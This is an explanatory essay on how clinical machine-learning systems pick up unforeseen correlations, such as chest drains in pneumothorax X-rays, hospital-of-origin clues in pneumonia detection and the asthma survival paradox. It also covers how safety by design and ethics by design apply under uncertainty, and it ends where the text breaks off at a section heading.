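# Safety by design and ethics by design for clinical AI that learns correlations its programmers did not foresee

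## How a clinical AI system comes to hold correlations nobody programmed

A clinical AI system is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray or blood test results, and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested dose. Most new systems use machine learning, in which developers write a procedure that derives the rule linking data to answer from the records of earlier patients. The rule may contain unforeseen correlations, which are statistical links that the trained model uses but its developers did not expect. Some are real medical signals, while others reflect how a hospital works or stand in for a patient's race or sex or for the cost of care.

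Safety by design means reducing hazards, the potential sources of harm to a patient, through choices developers make while designing and building a system. Ethics by design means turning ethical values into requirements that developers must meet and tasks they must complete at each stage of development. Both approaches require developers to do much of the work early. Whether early work can address a correlation nobody knows about depends on how the system acquired it, so this section first explains how such a system learns.

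### A written rule and a learned one

The treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs that follows the body's response to an infection, offers examples of both kinds of rule. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional practice in intensive care. The clinician aims for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg, gives intravenous fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight), and then, if the patient is still in shock, starts vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels. A programmer could write this in a few lines of code, and anyone could read and dispute every threshold. Doctors do dispute the single pressure target, because it probably does not suit every patient.

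The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London, uses 48 features from the electronic patient record to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor, in broad bands, for each four-hour window. Its developers made avoiding death the goal of training and let the system derive its recommendations from the outcomes of thousands of past patients. It has no blood-pressure target, and if it recommends a higher dose for a certain patient, no line of code contains the reason. The electronic record also omits fluid that a patient loses through skin and breath, so, as Habli and colleagues point out, the system could advise more fluid for someone who a doctor can see already has too much.

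### What training minimises

The AI Clinician learns from sequences of decisions and their results, a method known as reinforcement learning. Many clinical systems follow a simpler scheme, for which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the standard notation. Each past patient supplies a pair. The features, written x, are what the model receives: the pixels of an X-ray, say, or age, pulse and blood results. The label, written y, is the answer on record, for instance "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A collection of m such pairs forms the training data. The model is a function h that turns features into a prediction, h(x), and a loss function L gives a number for the distance between prediction and label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training searches for the h that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

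(1/m) Σ L(h(x_i), y_i)

The empirical risk is the average loss over all m training patients, where each patient's loss measures the error in the model's prediction against the recorded answer. Searching for the function with the lowest empirical risk is called empirical risk minimisation. In a modern neural network, the function h contains millions of adjustable numbers. The training program starts from more or less arbitrary values, computes the average loss on a batch of examples, shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The programmers choose the features, the labels, the loss and the family of functions to search, but the training program sets the numbers.

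The features appear in the formula only once, inside h, and the loss depends only on the prediction and the label. Two models that make the same predictions for the training patients therefore get the same score, even if one responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and the other to an object that happens to lie next to it. A feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether it is a sign of the disease, a result of the treatment or an accident of how the data were collected. Varshney and Alemzadeh note more generally that the standard formulation does not capture whether a model's features are causally related to the outcome. They also object that the usual loss measures an abstract distance rather than harm to people. A missed case that would have killed the patient adds as much to the sum as a missed case already under treatment.

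To check that a model has not merely memorised its examples, developers test it on patients whose data they held back from training. But these patients usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so a correlation in the training data also holds in the test data. Relying on that correlation therefore improves the model's score in testing as well as in training.

The problem begins with distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data a model is trained on and those it is used on. In statistical theory, the average error on a large enough sample approaches the expected error on new cases, provided that both come from the same probability distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh question whether this condition holds. The training examples may come from a different distribution, and if the developers can't find out which one, they can't apply the usual statistical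 corrections. Even a sample from the right distribution may include few or no patients with some rare combination of features. For such patients, the prediction depends on the family of functions the developers chose, with hardly any evidence to support it.

### Where such models are at work

Image classifiers take a scan and return a finding. Many are used in radiology, and Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,094 radiology authorisations among the 1,430 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted to AI devices by the end of 2025. The radiology total also includes software that processes or manages images and tools that plan radiotherapy. Lee and Youn warn that authorisation does not mean adoption. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024,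 and 58% used it to help radiologists identify features of interest on scans, according to a census summarised in the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In the United States, about a quarter of hospitals had FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), but more than half of the authorisations in Lee and Youn's count came after that year.

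Risk scores use a patient's health record to estimate, for example, how likely the patient is to deteriorate or to return to hospital after discharge. They are more common than image classifiers but attract less notice. In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI within the electronic record, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting how inpatients' conditions would progress.

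Language models produce text, and in their first stage of training the label is the next word of a document. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a 2024 survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in the electronic record and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. The present share is probably higher. Among individual doctors, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice. Some 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to help with diagnosis. The survey did not single out language models, but summaries and notes are typical work for them.

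### An invented example: the lung and the drain

Chest X-rays are the clearest example of how a good score can mislead. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 of them (the figures here are invented), of which 1,000 show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, where air has got between the lung and the chest wall. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Because staff took many of the X-rays after treatment had begun, 80% of those with a collapsed lung also show a drain. Drains also appear in 1% of the other 9,000, because doctors use them for other conditions too.

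A model that responds only to drains would flag 800 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity (the share of true cases that it finds) of 80%. It would also flag 90 patients whose lungs have not collapsed. Together with the 200 cases it misses, that makes 290 mistakes in 10,000, or an accuracy of 97.1%.

Suppose another model responds to the faint edge of the lung itself, finds 90% of the collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other films. It makes 370 mistakes, so its accuracy is 96.3%. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the empirical risk is 0.029 for the drain model and 0.037 for the lung model, so a procedure that minimises empirical risk will select the drain model.

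The hospital now runs both models in its emergency department, on patients whose lungs nobody has yet treated. One patient in ten still has a collapsed lung, but only 2% of those patients have a drain, left from some other problem. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 1% still have a drain.

| Model (invented figures) | X-rays | Collapsed lungs found, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
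|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to drains | Original collection | 800 | 90 | 80% | 97.1% |
| Responds to drains | Untreated patients | 20 | 90 | 2% | 89.3% |
| Responds to the lung edge | Original collection | 900 | 270 | 90% | 96.3% |
| Responds to the lung edge | Untreated patients | 900 | 270 | 90% | 96.3% |

The drain model now misses 980 out of 1,000 collapsed lungs. Its accuracy is still 89.3%, but a model that never flagged anyone would score 90%. Testing on data from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because the drain model again scores 97.1% there.

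The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the system will be used. A real network will normally respond to some mixture of drain and lung, and the mixture tends to favour whichever is easier to learn. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate it with a model that should recognise cows. If most of the training pictures show cows in pastures, the model may end up detecting grass and be less accurate on pictures of cows on a beach.

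### The study behind the example

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case of the drain problem, in a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed examples of the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not. He found that 80% had one, which is the figure used in the invented example.

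The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen film with the condition higher than a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, close to earlier published results, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The model did worse on the patients who most need detection, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill while a treated one is usually benign.

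An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had learned something about the disease itself. The comparison does not prove that the drain accounts for the whole gap, because nobody erased the drains from the films and ran the network again. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had also expected better results on the films with drains, partly because these were more numerous and had more reliable labels. But another check does point to the drain. When the researchers grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal values, drains appeared in 84% of the films in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many.

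The general problem is called hidden stratification. A label covers several distinct subgroups that nobody has marked, and the average hides a poor result in one of them. This can happen even when the model has not learned a shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. In a collection of limb X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, though the researchers who measured this gap thought it unlikely to matter to patients.

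The network and the dataset are old, but the problem persists. Boland and colleagues still describe the chest drain as a risk in popular X-ray collections, and they consider it impractical to track every possible shortcut in medical data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) uses hidden stratification to explain why imaging systems do well on average but fail on clinically meaningful groups. Developers commonly respond by breaking results down by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) acknowledges that this is essential for checking fairness, but the method cannot find a subgroup defined by something nobody recorded, as was the case with chest drains in CXR14 until a radiologist looked at the images.

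Engineers can make the software of a pacemaker or an infusion pump predictable because they define its functions tightly before anyone uses it. When a system learns from data, part of its behaviour is not settled until training ends, and a developer who then reads the average score may still not know what the system learned. Habli and colleagues conclude that safety considerations are "not fully resolvable during the design" of such a system. What can it mean to build safety and ethics in from the start when part of the system's behaviour is not yet settled?

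## What counts as an unforeseen correlation, and the clinical cases

A correlation is unforeseen when a trained model uses it and the developers did not expect it when they built the model. A model uses a feature only if its output would change if the feature changed while everything else about the patient stayed the same. A network can hold information about a feature without using it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite clinical work in which models often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this did not always make their predictions unfair. So if a network encodes which hospital an X-ray came from, its developers still have to find out whether its diagnosis depends on the hospital.

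The other condition is that the developers did not expect the link, which depends on how the link is described. Every correlation would be unforeseen if it were described by the millions of numbers inside a network, because nobody foresees their values. A workable test is to describe the link as a clinician would ("it reacts to the chest drain") and ask whether the developers had expected that.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

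Failing to foresee a correlation does not in itself excuse a team, because a careless team foresees very little. Responsibility depends more on whether the correlation was foreseeable, meaning that someone with the knowledge of the time could have predicted it with reasonable effort. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department had portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the image archive stored the emergency films in inverted colours, with air in white. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, discovered this only when they went through the images by hand. Staff who worked with the machines could presumably have told them. By contrast, eye specialists did not know before 2018 that a photograph of the retina reveals the patient's sex, so they could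 not have warned a developer.

Developers may also foresee a kind of correlation without foreseeing the particular one. A team that pools X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia can now expect a network to exploit the hospital of origin, even if nobody can say whether it will do so through a metal marker, a line of text or traces of file compression. *Biases in AI* (2025), an ethics review from Norway, similarly distinguishes biases that nobody knows about from known biases whose effect nobody knows. It places both under Knightian uncertainty, in which even the odds are unknown. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who expects trouble from the hospital of origin can balance the rates of disease across hospitals in the data without identifying the marker, while a developer who has never thought of it would not know to do this.

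Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlations", "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans", the last after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities study the same failure under different names and rarely cite one another. These terms all imply that the correlation is a fault, whereas "unforeseen" means only that the developers did not anticipate it. A model that relies on chest drains is using a shortcut even if its developers knew about the problem, and an unforeseen correlation may turn out to be medically sound.

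### Bugs, overfitting and invented facts

A software bug makes code do something the programmer did not intend, and someone can fix it by correcting the faulty line. An unforeseen correlation can come from code with no faulty line, because the training program lowered the average loss as its programmers intended. Running it again on the same data would produce much the same correlation. Mistakes in handling data can blur the distinction. The inverted films at Mount Sinai look like a bug in the archive, and a technician could have reversed the colours, but the emergency films also carried distinctive text that would still have identified them.

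Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model memorises chance details of its training patients. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals is enough to reveal it. Zech and colleagues took the usual precaution of checking their network on separate patients during training and stopping once the results no longer improved. They reported results only for films not used to train the network, and it still relied on the wrong features. More patients from the same hospitals would have reduced any overfitting but reinforced a correlation with the hospital.

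Language models also invent facts, such as a clinical trial that never took place. A reader can catch an invention by checking a single answer against a reliable source, but can detect an unforeseen correlation only by comparing the answers to different inputs. For example, a model's advice to rest at home may be defensible on its own, but the same symptoms typed without spelling mistakes may bring advice to see a doctor.

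### Two questions for sorting the cases

Developers can ask whether a correlation holds where the system will be used and whether clinicians can safely act on it. A correlation that does not hold there is unsafe to rely on, but some correlations hold almost everywhere and patients would still die if a hospital acted on them.

| Correlation | Does it hold where the system will be used? | Is it safe to act on? |
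|---|---|---|
| Hospital of origin and pneumonia | Not at a new hospital | No |
| Image collection and COVID-19 | Not at a new hospital | No |
| Ink beside a mole and melanoma | Not where doctors also mark harmless moles | No |
| Asthma and survival of pneumonia | Yes, while asthma patients get more intensive care | No |
| Tone or spelling of a message and the care advised | Unknown | No, if doctors would give the same advice either way |
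| Tissue around a breast tumour and survival | Yes, at one further hospital | Perhaps, for prognosis |
| Retinal photograph and sex | Probably | Depends on what the system does with it |

### The hospital, the collection and the pen

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. The NIH films came from CXR14, the collection in which Oakden-Rayner studied chest drains, and Mount Sinai supplied 42,396 films. They reserved 3,807 films from Indiana for external validation, which tests a model on data from sites that supplied none of its training data. Of the Mount Sinai films, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films.

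The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from NIH and Mount Sinai together, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It did better on the two hospitals combined than on either alone (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH) because the AUC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. In the two collections, 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH. About 73% of pairs therefore match a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia to an NIH film without it, and a rule that scores every Mount Sinai film higher gets all of them right. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. The rule therefore has an expected AUC of about 0.86, though it uses no information about the lungs. After outside reviewers had seen their analysis, the researchers tried this rule on the test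 films, and it scored 0.861.

The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right was a strong clue but not a necessary one. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

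To test whether the pneumonia network relied on this information, the team drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every sample, but the team varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on test films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana estimates are rough because those films included only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). The hospitals also differed in how ill their patients were and how readily the labelling software recorded pneumonia, but the balanced samples contained those differences too, and with them the AUC was not significantly lower in Indiana.

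COVID-19 classifiers showed a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a type of classifier that many groups had published in 2020. The films of infected patients came from one collection and the other films from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out films but between 0.7 and 0.8 on films from elsewhere. The researchers then mapped the pixels that most influenced the classifier and used another network to alter films until the classifier changed its answer. Both methods highlighted the left and right markers and other details outside the lungs. Zech's results were published more than a year before the pandemic began, so at least the kind of correlation was foreseeable.

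Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network on images of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas. Without ink, the network found 22 of the melanomas and raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 harmless moles. With violet ink, it found all 23, but false alarms rose to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the false alarms fell to 3. Since the moles were the same throughout, the ink is the obvious explanation for the rise in false alarms. The network probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because its training images showed ink beside melanomas more often than beside harmless moles.

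Those three studies tested networks from 2021 or earlier, but newer designs have the problem too. Delzer and Bender describe such links as common in popular datasets, including medical ones. Achara and colleagues add that people may not be able to see the clue, since networks can tell sex and race from a brain scan and clinicians generally can't. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, on breast ultrasound. It classified images reliably, but the regions most relevant to its answer could lie outside the lesion, whereas an older network tended to concentrate on the lesion. The relevance maps show where the network's evidence came from, but they don't show that it would misdiagnose patients at another hospital.

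### True in the records, dangerous to act on

Some correlations hold up in external validation but are still of little use. Doctors order portable X-rays for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, so a network might learn to assign a higher risk of pneumonia to every portable film. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could generalise well but have limited clinical value. It would mostly flag patients whom doctors already know to be very ill.

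*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project of the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. But another model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, a rule that could have led to deaths if hospitals had used it to decide whom to admit. The doctors explained that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

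The rule described the records correctly. Training estimates P(death | asthma), the share of asthma patients who died under the care they received. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(death | asthma, sent home), and the records include few such patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The model would rank asthma patients as lower risk, and a doctor who sent one home because of that ranking would raise the patient's risk of death from 5% to 20%.

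External validation would probably have missed this, since other hospitals also give asthma patients priority. The correlation would also reverse once hospitals acted on it by sending these patients home, because more of them would die.

The team could have deleted the rule about asthma, but the neural network had presumably learned the same correlation, along with others that nobody had spotted, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 patients with an additive model, which shows the effect of each factor separately. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

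The misleading pattern is in the records, so a newer architecture does not remove it. Any model trained on treated patients' outcomes can learn it unless the developers account for the treatment. This includes the scores that many hospitals now use to predict deterioration.

### How a patient writes

A language model's input includes the patient's writing style. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 summaries of cancer patients with their questions and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where patients ask clinicians for advice. They changed each text in nine ways meant to preserve the medical content. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone more uncertain or more colourful, and introduced exclamation marks, spelling mistakes, extra spaces, all capitals or all lower case. Four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, answered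 every version. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation. Beyond it, the alterations changed the models' advice on managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 6.4 points for stray spaces, 7.0 for spelling mistakes and 12.9 for colourful language. In cases a clinician had also assessed, the alterations made the models about 4 points more likely to advise staying at home when the patient needed more care. With stray spaces inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

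Nobody had programmed GPT-4 to respond to spacing. MIT News reported that the models use such information "in previously unknown ways", and quoted Gourabathina as saying that developers often train and test them on exam questions, which is very different from judging how serious a real case is. GPT-4's training text is not public, so outsiders can measure this dependence on spacing but can't trace its source.

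It is clearer that the effect exists than which direction it takes. The measure of reduced care counts changes towards less care without subtracting changes towards more. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that the answers are brittle, not that a given alteration will reliably push advice one way. They also used a single small model, Llama-3-8B, both to rewrite the gender and tone of the messages and to classify the answers.

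Doctors may also react to tone, so the models need a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 36 medical students and found that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. When given AI-written summaries, the students recommended fewer tests and more care at home, while the models' advice hardly changed. A larger follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten qualified physicians on cases from four collections. It took the majority view of three physicians on the unaltered text as the right answer. Before the tone was changed, GPT-4o got 91.7% of answers right, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its score fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful.

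A rewritten message might mean something different to a doctor, since a patient who suddenly can't spell may be having a stroke. So the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The researchers concede that an unchanged recommendation does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent, but the gap is hard to explain if the models were responding only to the symptoms. This time most models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewrites often strengthened that tendency.

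None of those five models is among the strongest of 2026. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how patients' wording affects the answers of eight models, including the somewhat newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received abstracts of clinical trials and a question in a positive or negative form, such as whether a treatment works or does not work. Both forms came with the same abstracts, so the conclusion should have been the same. Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. Agreement dropped in all eight models, and the overall odds of agreement fell by about a fifth. This effect is real but small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency, since identical questions already produced conflicting conclusions almost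 one time in four. The effect grew in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a view. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o, whose accuracy dropped when the prompt presented another person's opinion as definite.

### Links that medicine did not know

Pathologists judge a breast tumour largely by how its cancer cells look. Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, gave their software 6,642 measurements from each tissue image, including many of the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They trained it on 248 patients in the Netherlands and tested it on 328 in Vancouver. The software's score was associated with survival in both groups, even after the researchers adjusted for the usual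 clinical and molecular factors. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells. The researchers had chosen to measure the stroma, so they foresaw that it might be linked to survival, but they did not know which features would matter or how strong the association would be.

A relevance map of Beck's software would have highlighted areas outside the cancer cells. Bai and colleagues treat relevance outside the lesion as a sign of failure. They may well be right about their ultrasound network, but a relevance map can't distinguish irrelevant background from tissue whose importance medicine has overlooked.

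*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age to within about three and a quarter years on average and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had not known that a retinal photograph shows a person's sex. The test patients, 12,026 in one group and 999 in the other, came from the same two sources as the training patients, so the study had no external validation in the strict sense. Some difference in how the cameras captured men and women could in principle have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, given an AUC of 0.97 across such different collections.

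Predicting a patient's sex has no clinical value in itself, because the patient's record already contains it. The finding matters for other systems because a network that screens for eye disease could use the patient's sex even if its developers never supplied it. Whether that is harmless depends on the task.

### Should developers ban everything unforeseen?

A policy of allowing only correlations that clinicians have approved in advance would have excluded Beck's stromal features, and developers train on data partly to find what experts have missed. The argument for the policy is that nobody can assess the danger of a correlation that nobody has described. The asthma rule, for example, looked like an ordinary finding until doctors read it.

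The engineer can reasonably reply that the ban could apply only to products, leaving scientists free to study the stroma, publish, and return a few years later with an approved feature. This is feasible for a model that uses a handful of named measurements. It is harder in practice for an image network, because somebody would have to list what the network uses. Zech's network had 6,963,081 adjustable parameters, and he and his colleagues call the available methods for examining such a network inexact. The developers could comply only by giving up that type of model.

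Whether experts approved a correlation in advance is also a poor guide to its safety. Clinicians expected a single blood-pressure target to suit patients with sepsis, but it probably does not suit all of them. Anaesthetists relied on general anaesthetics for well over a century with no agreed account of how they work, because experience had shown what they did to patients. A surprising correlation is worth investigating, but whether to keep it should depend on how it behaves in use and what happens to patients when clinicians follow it. The review *Biases in AI* takes a compatible view, that some biases will remain unknown after every reasonable effort, and that developers should remove what they can and be open about the consequences of the rest.

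### What evidence moves a correlation from one group to another

A newly discovered correlation is usually hard to classify at first, and classifying it takes more than one kind of evidence. A controlled change to the input, such as adding ink to the same mole or typing errors to the same message, shows whether the model uses the correlation, but not whether that use is justified.

External validation tests whether the correlation holds elsewhere. Beck's result held up in Vancouver, but Zech's network was less accurate in Indiana. A drop in accuracy can also come from sicker patients or different labelling habits, so attributing it to the hospital itself requires a test such as Zech's samples with shifted disease rates. A stable result is reassuring only if the new site does not share the practice that produced the correlation.

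Telling a discovery from another asthma rule requires finding out how the records came about, especially who received which treatment and why. Doctors knew which patients had asthma and treated them differently because of it, but pathologists did not grade the stromal features that Beck's software measured, so those features are very unlikely to have directly affected anyone's treatment. They might still accompany something that doctors did notice, such as the size of the tumour, so it matters that Beck and colleagues allowed for the usual factors.

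A doctor cannot tell what to do from a prediction of survival alone, even a sound one. Someone must also compare patients whose clinicians follow the model with similar patients whose clinicians work without it. Zech and colleagues call for prospective tests at a variety of sites under real-world conditions, and for an assessment of how the system affects diagnosis.

A correlation can also stop holding when a hospital changes how it works. If Mount Sinai bought the same portable machines for the emergency department as for the wards, a network that had learned to recognize the machine could no longer use it to tell whether a patient was in the emergency department or on a ward. Its predictions could get worse even though neither the patients nor the software had changed.

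## What safety by design means when the hazard is not yet known

Developers cannot list every correlation a clinical model will learn, or every later change at the hospitals that use it. Engineers in older fields have a similar problem, since nobody can list every way a bridge might fail. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) says that engineers respond with methods that reduce uncertainty as well as risk. In decision theory, people decide under risk when they know the probability of each outcome, as in roulette. They decide under uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities, or know them too roughly, and they may not know all the outcomes either.

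Hansson argues that safe design requires more than minimising risk, the sum of possible harms weighted by their probabilities. In his example, a shipbuilder presents convincing plans for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they would save on average, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. He holds that a good engineer should still install the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and a mistake would be disastrous.

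Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the distinction, though they mention the view that probabilities can express all uncertainty. Some decision theorists would say the engineer only needs to add a probability that the calculation is wrong. Hansson's reason for keeping the distinction is that it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible error.

Builders have long used safety factors to allow for errors they cannot foresee. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is designed to carry twice the greatest load expected. Standard accounts of structural mechanics give five reasons for the extra strength: heavier loads than foreseen, weaker material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, but they cannot do this for an unknown mechanism.

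### What people mean by "safe by design"

People use the phrase "safety by design" in at least three ways, as van de Poel and Robaey note in *Safe-by-Design* (2017). It can mean that designers assess risks during design. It can mean that they build protective measures into the product, such as a genetic kill switch that shuts down the cell of a modified microbe. Or it can mean that the finished technology carries no risk.

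Van de Poel and Robaey use "safe by design" to mean built-in safety measures, which require early assessment. They reject the idea that it guarantees no risk, because a new technology involves too many uncertainties for any strategy to eliminate every danger. Safety mechanisms engineered into cells still let an estimated one cell in a million escape. Drug developers test their products early and often, yet 578 drugs have left the market for safety reasons. A hospital whose supplier calls a diagnostic system safe by design should therefore find out whether the supplier means built-in measures, early assessment or a guarantee of no risk.

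### Five kinds of uncertainty

A designer's options depend on what the designer does not know. Van de Poel and Robaey distinguish five situations, and the clinical correlations already described include an example of each.

| Kind of uncertainty | What designers know | A clinical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What may go wrong, and how probable it is | Ink beside a mole, once a test has measured how many false alarms it adds |
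| Scenario uncertainty | The bad outcome, but not every path to it | Missed pneumonia at a new hospital, when nobody knows which clue to the hospital of origin the network relies on |
| Ignorance | Neither all the paths nor all the bad outcomes | Before 2018, any unequal treatment of men and women by a network that could tell a patient's sex from the retina |
| Indeterminacy | That the outcome depends on what people will do | Asthma and survival of pneumonia, which becomes dangerous if doctors send patients home because of it |
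| Normative ambiguity | That people disagree about which outcomes are bad, or how bad | The tone of a message and advice to seek more care, which may reassure one patient and burden another with needless tests |

A correlation can move from one row to another. Chest drains were a case of scenario uncertainty until Oakden-Rayner's labels made it possible to measure error rates, which brought them closer to a risk. But those rates come from one collection, and Hansson warns that a good estimate of a failure rate may not apply in a new setting. *Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* lists unannounced updates to the electronic record and changes in how clinicians work among the causes of dataset shift, and both can change a clinical setting without the developers' involvement.

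Ignorance also comes in two forms. A team has what van de Poel and Robaey call recognised ignorance if it knows that it doesn't know something, such as whether its network responds to the make of scanner. It can then investigate. With unrecognised ignorance, the team doesn't know that there is anything to find out. Builders, for example, used asbestos before anyone knew that it caused deadly diseases. In a milder case, sunscreen containing titanium dioxide nanoparticles damaged prefabricated steel roofs when construction workers' sweat dripped onto them. Someone testing the sunscreen on skin would have had no reason to test it on a roof.

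Most of the correlations that researchers have found in clinical models belong under scenario uncertainty. Developers did not expect these correlations, but the possible harms were missed diagnoses, false alarms and the wrong level of care, which have long been familiar in medicine.

### Four engineering strategies applied to machine learning

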